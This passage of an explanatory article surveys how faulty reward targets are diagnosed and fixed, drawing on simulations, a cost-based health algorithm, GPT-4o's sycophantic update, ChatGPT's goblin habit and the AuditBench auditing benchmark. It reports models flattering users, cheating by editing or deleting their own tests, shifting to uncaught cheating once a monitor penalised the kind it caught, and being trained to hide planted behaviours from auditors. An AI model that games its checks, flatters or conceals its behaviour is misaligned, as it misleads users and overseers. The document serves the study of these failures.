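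| Pandemic | Health, the economy and the political cost of lockdowns | Health and the economy | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Diabetes | The patient's health | Mainly the cost of treatment | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Traffic | Short commutes | Average speed | Blocks the on-ramp |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes watered | Tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler, where they all look watered |

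Only the pandemic proxy simply omits a concern. The traffic proxy measures the right concern badly, and the tomato proxy contains a spurious reward. The diabetes proxy measures cost instead of health risk. Pan and colleagues had earlier done the reverse, using health risk as the proxy and the cost to a patient with little money as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. Which objective counts as omitted therefore depends on whose values define the true reward.

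*Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows how much harm these proxies can do, and how much of it designers can prevent without asking anyone for preferences. It compares a cautious baseline with policies trained on the proxy, on the proxy with a penalty for deviating from the baseline, and on the true reward. The table shows the true reward each one earns, with results for the best version of the penalty. The diabetes and traffic figures are in thousands.

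| Simulation | Baseline | Proxy | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With the penalty, policies closed about 85 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best available policy in the diabetes and traffic simulations, but only 21 percent in the pandemic simulation. One case can't establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that staying near sensible behaviour prevents extremes without giving the policy any information about the political cost.

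### What the repairs achieved

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the task harder by using weaker reference policies in some simulations and moving the tomatoes. They compared their method with five alternatives. The first trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The second used people's comparisons to learn a reward from scratch, and the third was Cao and colleagues' method. The last two added the penalty to the second and third methods.

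After two rounds of comparisons, the repaired reward led to better behaviour than any alternative in three of the four simulations and tied with learning from scratch in the fourth, traffic. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative in all four and had always outperformed the reference policy. These results are averages of only three training runs, so the researchers later added six more. With nine runs, the repair method was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in every simulation except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than it once the comparisons had begun.

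The tomato garden example shows why the reference policy matters. Under Cao and colleagues' method, the robot always headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way. Comparing these runs with each other showed that passing more tomatoes was better, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes. The robot kept returning to the same part of the garden and never found the rest.

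The rule about which run to change also mattered. Without the two penalties, the repair method did worse in every simulation. In the garden, the correction raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the robot copied that policy, much as in the table of the three runs.

The method could also cope with some proxies that gave too little reward, so failures like the fourth run are not inevitable. When the researchers removed the term for vehicle speed from the true traffic reward and used the result as a proxy, one round of comparisons repaired it. The method also repaired a proxy that penalised visits to a third of the tomatoes, though this took more comparisons than repairing the original proxy.

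All the preferences in these experiments came from the known true reward, with random errors added. The simulated judgments therefore included the political damage from every lockdown and gave it exactly the right weight. Real reviewers looking at charts of infections and hospital beds might not notice that damage. They would also have many comparisons to make, since each round in the pandemic simulation paired 79 runs of one policy with 79 of the other, for a total of 6,241. In the tomato garden, slightly noisier preferences did no harm, but performance fell when the noise doubled.

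A repaired reward can also fail when a new policy is trained on it for longer than the policies in the repair loop. When the researchers trained new policies this way on the final rewards, behaviour stayed as good or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulation. They recommend training a new policy for only as long as the policies in the loop. Following this advice means treating the repaired reward as another proxy, reliable only for behaviour similar to what people compared.

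### From a correction to a named value

A correction can show a designer where the proxy is wrong, but it doesn't name what is missing. Suppose the designers of the pandemic policy sort its days into four groups and find these average corrections:

| Restrictions | Few hospital patients | Many hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Loose | 0 | 0 |

The pattern suggests that people object to restrictions they can see no reason for. If the proxy had only given the economy too little weight, strict days would probably need a similar correction however full the hospitals were. Political unrest, a feeling that such restrictions are unfair, or a mistaken belief that they don't work would each explain the objection and lead to the same corrections.

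Even the location of the fault is uncertain. A pandemic run has 192 steps, but each comparison gives only one answer about whole runs, so the network has to infer which steps people objected to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this difficulty explains some of the noise in their results. The negative corrections are also weak evidence that people disliked something in the rejected runs, because the loss favours lowering the rejected run's reward. The method would tend to produce these negative corrections even if people had chosen the reference runs for some benefit they offered.

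To identify the missing value, designers need to record candidate features in every run. They can then look for a pattern in the corrections, as they would in the residuals of people's ratings. If several features fit, designers can separate them with new comparisons, such as one between two equally strict lockdowns with equally empty hospitals, only one of which leads to protests. They can also ask people to explain their choices, which would expose a mistaken belief that comparisons alone could not distinguish from a value.

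A language model could suggest the candidates. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had language models control an agent in small grid worlds with a hidden safety concern. After every three attempts, the model learned which steps had been dangerous, but not why, and wrote itself a new set of rules. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and pushing it straight down traps it in a corner permanently. The direct route earns 45 points on the visible reward but only 35 on the true one, while a detour earns 43 on both. After one round, the model wrote that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north and safe from the west.

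Gallego regards such rules as correct reasoning about the hazard. This one identifies the dangerous move but leaves out the reason, which is that the box can't be moved out of the corner again. In a room where a push from the west trapped the box, an agent that followed the rule would do what its designers wanted to prevent. In another world, pressing a button disables a mechanism that can interrupt the agent. The model's rule called the button's cell a "dangerous hazard" and didn't mention interruption. Both rules are easier to read than a neural network's correction, but they too describe where the harm happens and not which value it violates.

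The warnings in these experiments came from the hidden true reward, as did the simulated preferences in the repair experiments. False alarms on half of the safe steps lowered performance by 15 percent on average and by 59 percent in the worst case. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are the more likely problem when reviewers overlook a harm, but expects them to be more damaging. The models also needed a full description of how each world worked. Without one, they could not generate alternative routes, and the warnings didn't help. They probably also relied on prior knowledge of hazards, and Gallego leaves open how well they would do in an unfamiliar environment.

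## Investigations of three deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers could check a diagnosis against the true reward, which nobody can do with a system in everyday use. Even so, investigators have traced unwanted behaviour back to the training target in an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, in a ChatGPT update that flattered people, and in later ChatGPT models that kept mentioning goblins. The evidence is much stronger for the health-care algorithm than for either ChatGPT case.

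### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive per patient, so health systems often use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets a place. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one used by a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

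The algorithm's makers trained it to predict a single number, called the label, from the previous year's insurance claims. Training improves the prediction of the label and doesn't account for anything else the hospital cares about, so the label works like a proxy reward even though this isn't reinforcement learning.

The researchers found the anomaly by comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

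To measure the effect on who got help, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, so that cannot explain the gap. It may instead have predicted its label poorly for Black patients, perhaps because its training data included fewer of them. The label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, so the researchers compared predicted costs with actual costs to check.

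| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Patients with equal scores later had roughly equal costs, whatever their race, so the algorithm was doing what its makers had trained it to do. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) presents the case as a puzzle for economics students. They learn that the score ignores race and is equally accurate for both groups, and have to guess what it predicts.

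Costs differ from needs because people don't always get the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients costs $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

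The researchers also checked whether the care programme could have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled, and they ruled out a large effect. Doctors did not correct much of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of risk scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, and if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9 percent.

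### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested this explanation by training three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label, and evaluating them on patients held back from training. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each algorithm scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all chronic conditions |
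|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Since only the label differed, it must have caused the change in who was selected. The table also works as a version of the scoring test. The cost-based selection scores higher than the health-based one at finding the most expensive patients, so better training on the same label would not have fixed the problem.

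The 26.7 percent is well below the 46.5 percent in the earlier simulation. That simulation used patients' actual health in the coming year, which no algorithm can know in advance.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

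Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the measure of bias counted chronic conditions. A more independent check would be whether the gaps in blood pressure and laboratory results also closed, or whether the newly selected patients benefited more from the programme. The tests also used existing records. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the maker were still working on a version for future release.

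The fault was a mismeasured feature, because the makers wanted to identify patients with complex health needs but measured those needs by spending. We can also describe this as two simpler faults, since the label omitted untreated illness and gave spurious credit for good access to care. Under either description, the repair is to replace the label. A correction for race would have treated a consequence of the fault and missed white patients who also struggled to get care.

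Whether the label left something out also depends on what the hospital wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of label, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the whole industry used similar ones. A hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would have had no reason to change anything.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, even when they are wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was completed.

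Some people at OpenAI noticed a problem before the release, but accounts differ on how specific their warnings were. OpenAI reports that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, which employees called HH, too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

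HH did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' impressions. Users complained immediately after the release.

The trial was unlikely to reveal this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added a reward based on the same clicks. If people approve of flattery, a model that flatters them will do well both in training and in the trial.

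OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement about the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of May 2 describes several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs-up signal probably worsened the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

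Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 7 points and a flattering one 5. Two new signals each give the candid answer 5 points and the flattering one 8. The total reward is a weighted average of all three.

| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Primary 75%, one new signal 25% | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| Primary 50%, two new signals 25% each | 6.0 | 6.5 |

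Together, the two new signals make flattery the best policy, even though nobody has changed how the primary reward scores it. Either signal would be harmless by itself, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

### How well the evidence supports OpenAI's account

The best way to test this explanation would be an ablation, in which engineers retrain the model without one ingredient and see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI does not appear to have published one. It calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have" contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they don't describe a retraining experiment either.

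Even an ablation could mislead if the changes interacted. In the example above, removing either new signal and returning its weight to the primary reward would end the flattery. An investigator who removed only one signal would conclude that it alone was the cause. They would have to remove each separately to learn that the flattery depended on both.

Withdrawing HH was a poor test because it reversed every change at once. OpenAI had also edited the system prompt (instructions given to the model with every conversation) the night before, and reports that this reduced much of the harm without any change to the reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the earlier version that replaced HH was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. If the thumbs-up reward was new in HH, it can't explain flattery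 in that earlier version.

One rival explanation is that models become sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through their training, using three tests of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

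Three of the four increases were in one model, OLMo 3. Its largest increase after fine-tuning came later, during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Its score on a test of whether models echo a user's opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent in that stage, so an investigator who blamed the preference data for this increase would have examined the wrong stage.

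This is at most weak evidence against OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues explain how much sycophancy a model has after each stage, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o had more than another. Fine-tuning could have caused most of the sycophancy in both versions, and the reward could have caused the increase. The open models also learned from prepared sets of preferences, not from the clicks of ChatGPT users. However, OpenAI's updates include new post-training, which normally begins with fine-tuning, and the company has not published enough to rule out a change in the example answers used in fine-tuning.

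The proposed mechanism is at least plausible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. Only OpenAI could check whether the rewards for HH met this condition.

If OpenAI is right, the update had a spurious reward for flattery and gave too little weight to the primary reward, which opposed it. But in its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which suggests a second fault, an omitted objective. Restoring the primary reward's weight might be enough to correct the first fault, but it would not correct the second if the primary reward also ignores how people feel about their conversations months later.

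OpenAI already valued candour before the incident. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for sycophancy.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The third investigation began with a much less serious problem. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how employees looked for the cause.

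After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The overall numbers did not seem alarming, so OpenAI did not investigate further until users and employees noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

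This time the employees compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, called Nerdy, produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that if the models were simply following a fashion on the internet, the word would have been spread more evenly.

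The difference could still have come from the Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the world's strangeness. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

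OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that would produce 76.2 percent is 21, with higher scores in 16. If creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would show higher scores about once in 75 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

But the comparison doesn't prove that the words earned the reward. Answers that mention a goblin are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Scoring the same answers again with an ordinary noun in place of the creature would show whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness. Training would have made goblins more frequent in either case. But only if the reward favoured the words themselves would penalising them remove the incentive without changing the personality.

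### How the habit could have spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of creatures also rose without it. Employees tracked outputs with and without the prompt during training and found that the rate of mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. The same pattern would also appear if something else, such as the example answers used in fine-tuning, had made creatures more common everywhere.

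OpenAI proposes that reused outputs helped to spread the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers mention goblins.
2. The model produces more such answers during reinforcement learning.
3. Engineers use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model that learns from those examples mentions goblins more readily, including in ordinary conversations.

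Employees searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were justified. This supports the third step but doesn't show how much those examples contributed.

Outside experiments suggest that the examples could matter a lot. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that mention goblins. Some of the training used no system prompt, and some used a persona prompt, which in certain runs was the opening line of the Nerdy prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins after training.

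| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the persona alone barely affected the model's other answers. After the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the habit's rate under other prompts by another 21.6 points. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that reusing outputs helped the habit spread beyond the persona. The reused examples could have caused most of that spread, since they alone brought the rate under other prompts to 46.4 percent.

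These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and a habit learned by reinforcement learning may spread more easily. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model cheated in 49.8 percent of answers under its training prompt and in 53.6 percent under one that prohibited cheating. So the Nerdy reward might have spread the goblin habit directly, without any reused answers. It is unknown which route mattered more in OpenAI's models.

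### What the later changes prove

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. This confirms that Nerdy conversations produced many of the mentions, but it doesn't show whether the reward contributed. If all Nerdy users switched to other personalities and the model stayed the same, mentions would fall by about 66 percent whether the extra goblins came from the reward or only from the prompt.

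OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy system prompt therefore cannot have been the whole problem. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained the creature words, so the increase fits the proposed loop, but it also fits a different source that Nerdy merely amplified.

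For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. It has not reported how often models trained after both changes mention creatures. Even if they stopped, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Filtering alone might have been enough, or the reward might have brought the habit back if OpenAI had only filtered the data. Distinguishing these possibilities would require training one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered.

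In Codex, OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins. This suppresses the symptom only in that product, and users can bring the goblins back by deleting the instruction.

Some readers have objected that OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the model began mentioning goblins rather than some other creature, since a reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. One reader suggested that the models had picked up the habit from a popular blogger's post that nicknamed GPT-5 a "research goblin". But people had apparently noticed the goblins in April 2025, months before the post and well before GPT-5.1.

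The objection is fair, though its importance depends on the purpose of the investigation. Ending the habit requires knowing what sustains it, and the first goblin may have been an accident of sampling. But to prevent another such habit, investigators need to know why a reward for playful writing favoured creatures at all. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a language model that itself favoured goblins, from people's ratings or from written criteria. Any of these could give the trained model a similar preference for some other word.

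The simplest description of the fault is that the reward wrongly favoured creature words, but it may also have left out variety. OpenAI acknowledges that a single "little goblin" could be charming. People objected to the repetition, and a reward that scores each answer separately can't detect repetition across conversations. If variety was left out, a model no longer rewarded for mentioning goblins could still develop another repetitive habit, such as mentioning pirates.

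### Why some causes were easier to find

The table compares the three investigations.

| | Health-care algorithm | GPT-4o update | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Outside researchers | Expert testers, then users | Users and employees |
| Main evidence for the cause | Equal costs but unequal illness at the same score | The list of changes in the update | Higher rewards for outputs with creature words |
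| Rival causes excluded | Race as an input, poor prediction of costs | None conclusively | An internet fashion, the Nerdy prompt alone |
| Likely fault | Need mismeasured as cost | Spurious reward for flattery, too little weight on the primary reward | Spurious reward for creature words, perhaps with variety omitted |
| Did changing only the training target remove the problem? | Mostly, in tests on past records | No published test | No published test |

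Access to the training target made the biggest difference. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and label, so they could find the fault and train alternatives to test their explanation of it. They describe this access as unusual because most commercial algorithms are secret. OpenAI's employees had similar access to the company's rewards, but outsiders have only the company's description of what they found. Automated reward reconstruction could provide an independent check, but it would need samples from suitable versions of the model from before and after training.

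The investigations were also easier when there was something to count. A computer can search millions of conversations for "goblin", and hospitals already record chronic conditions. Sycophancy is harder to measure because it covers several behaviours. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, but more likely to give flattering or evasive personal advice. Whether fine-tuning made them more sycophantic depends on which behaviour a designer counts. OpenAI had no count of sycophancy for GPT-4o, so it had to weigh testers' impressions against favourable numbers.

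A countable symptom helps an investigation only if someone thinks to count it. OpenAI included goblins in its first check because one researcher had happened to come across them. Similarly, anyone who checked only how well the health-care algorithm predicted costs would have missed the racial gap in its scores.

Comparing subgroups narrowed down the causes. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs but different levels of illness, which suggested that the problem was in the label. Mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy conversations, which led employees to a particular reward. The whole GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, and the earlier trial compared complete versions of the model, so no group of users received the new reward without the other changes. OpenAI could still compare people who used memory with those who didn't. It reports that memory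 made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

These advantages make the cases poor guides to how hard a typical diagnosis would be, particularly since companies choose which investigations to publish. The investigators also had help identifying the missing value. The care programmes already aimed to find patients with complex needs, and OpenAI had already written that its models should not be sycophantic, so in both cases the investigators had to find where training had failed to include a known value. The goblin case comes closest to revealing a value that nobody had written down, and OpenAI learned of that value because people got tired of reading about goblins.

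## Testing a diagnosis and measuring how often diagnoses are right

The strongest test of a diagnosis is to retrain the system with only the reward changed. OpenAI has not reported doing this for either the flattery or the goblins. With less effort, designers can also check whether the suspected omission fits the known anomaly and whether it predicts how the system behaves in a new situation.

### Fit, prediction and retraining

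A suspected omission fits the known anomaly if the proxy scores the anomaly at least as high as the intended behaviour, and adding the missing term makes the intended behaviour score higher. *R²PO* (2026) describes such a case. A language model received a format reward if its response contained the tags that mark off its reasoning and its answer, but the evaluation script accepted each tag only once. Late in training, the model began to write redundant reasoning blocks, which did not lower its training reward but made its responses fail the evaluation.

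The reward was the same for one block as for several, so the omission explains why training didn't stop the habit but not why it began. An omission that fits the anomaly is also easy to find, and a good fit rules out only values that the anomaly didn't affect. For example, a missing penalty for breakage and a missing penalty for noise would both fit people's objection to the box-moving robot's plan A.

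Only people's reactions to plans C and D, which differ in breakage but not in noise, can separate these candidates, because a robot trained on progress alone picks plan C whichever value is missing. The robot's choice is still worth checking. If it picked plan D, something other than progress would be influencing it, and the designers would have misunderstood their reward or training.

Researchers often score a diagnosis by its predictions. *Pando* (2026) supplies 720 language models, each trained to make decisions by a known rule. *How to train your model organism* (2026) follows *Pando*'s procedure, in which one language model states the rule after seeing 10 decisions and another uses that statement to predict 90 more.

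A wrong diagnosis can predict well if it is close to the right one. Pope and colleagues gave a model one of 36 personas through an added instruction, then used their method to describe how its answers differed from the original model's. The method produced 35 descriptions for each persona, and on average 34.6 passed a blinded test on new prompts. Only about 65 percent matched the planted persona. The others typically described a related but less specific trait.

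A correct diagnosis can also fail a test. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a preference in a reward model, and the policy trained on it showed the preference at only 17 to 23 percent of its original strength. An investigator who sampled only a few answers could easily have missed the preference and rejected the correct diagnosis.

Retraining is a stronger test because the designers change the suspected cause themselves. They add a breakage penalty, train again and see whether the anomaly disappears. They also retrain with the original reward, and separately with an irrelevant term added, such as a penalty that is the same for plans A and B. If the anomaly disappears in those runs too, the designers can't attribute its disappearance to the breakage penalty.

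Noise would be a poor choice of irrelevant term, because a noise penalty also makes the robot abandon plan A. To find out which penalty is right, the designers would have to let the retrained robots choose between plans C and D, then ask people about the result.

| Result | What it excludes | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A missing breakage penalty fits the anomaly | Values that the anomaly didn't affect | People objected to something else about plan A |
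| People object to plan C | Noise as their only complaint | A bug or an old habit caused the original anomaly |
| Retraining with a breakage penalty ends the anomaly | Causes that the penalty can't influence | Any retraining, or any new term, would have ended it |
| Retraining with an irrelevant term does not | Extra training or a change of reward as such | The penalty works by discouraging something that accompanies breakage |

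Researchers can make the cleanest comparison only when they know the correct reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trains one model on a faulty reward and another on the correct one, so that any systematic difference between them comes from the reward. Designers who don't have the correct reward can only add the term they suspect is missing.

Even then, success shows only that adding the term is enough to end the anomaly. The original cause may have been something else, as with the pit worth 5 in Jueng's grid, where the agent had explored too little.

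Each version also needs several training runs. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted faults in the software that passes information between a simulated environment and the training program. On one task, 255 runs had learning curves that looked normal, but 5 of them scored more than three standard deviations below fault-free runs. There were only 13 fault-free runs for comparison, so even these low scores could have been due to chance. If such a fault affected only one side of a retraining experiment, the designers might attribute its effect to the new term.

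### Fixes that leave the fault in place

A new reward term can remove the anomaly that people complained about without correcting what caused it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a language model on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and the code that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears only once, or substituting an easier problem.

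Ward and colleagues gave the training program a monitor that caught only the first kind of cheating, replacing the test. Without a penalty, the model did this in most of its attempts. When they penalised the attempts the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing the test altogether and instead deleted the check in about 26 percent of attempts. Anyone relying on the monitor could have concluded that the cheating was over. The penalty would have passed the retraining test for the original anomaly, yet the model could still earn reward by editing its own test.

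In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious version of this in a model they trained with a penalty on long answers.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the harm. One explanation is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

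Designers who checked only answer length would have called this a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring a fixed set of answers can't, in general, reveal the problem, even if the designers know the true reward of every answer. The same corrected reward can help one starting model and harm another. They recommend training policies on the old and new rewards from at least two different starting models, then comparing the policies' true reward and several features that the fix did not target, including confidence and sycophancy.

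A review of 30 published works on correcting learned rewards or preferences found none that reported enough evidence to establish that the correction had succeeded. Twelve showed an improvement in the trained model, but not whether another fault had grown at the same time. Measuring more features would reduce the risk of missing such a fault, though a fault could still move to a feature that nobody measured.

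### What a passed test is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often wrong diagnoses would pass too. Suppose designers give a diagnosis a 30 percent chance of being right before they test it, and right diagnoses pass the test 90 percent of the time. If wrong ones pass 40 percent of the time, the probability after a pass is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 = 49 percent

| Result | Wrong diagnoses pass 40% of the time | Wrong diagnoses pass 5% of the time |
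|---|---|---|
| Pass | 49% | 89% |
| Fail | 7% | 4% |

Right diagnoses pass both tests equally often, but wrong ones pass the weaker test more often, so designers should look for a result that would be surprising if their diagnosis were false. Passing three independent versions of the weaker test would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right to 83 percent, which is still lower than after a single pass on the stronger test. In practice, repeated tests are rarely independent, because an almost correct diagnosis that passes once will probably pass again.

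Nobody knows these pass rates in a real incident. Researchers can estimate them only from cases where they already know what the reward function left out, usually because they left it out on purpose.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (2026) has the largest set of results on planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained copies of one language model to have 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The team instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. These combinations produced 56 models.

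A second language model investigated each model by questioning it, sometimes with an extra tool, and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. That tool had another language model write many openings of plain text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format.

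These averages combine very different success rates. The best tool succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31 percent on those trained on conversations. Continuing plain text probably worked well on the first two groups because they had learned their behaviour from plain text. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

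Later tools have improved on some of these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83 to 91 percent on the models trained on documents, using a tool that pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With it, the investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time across all 56 models.

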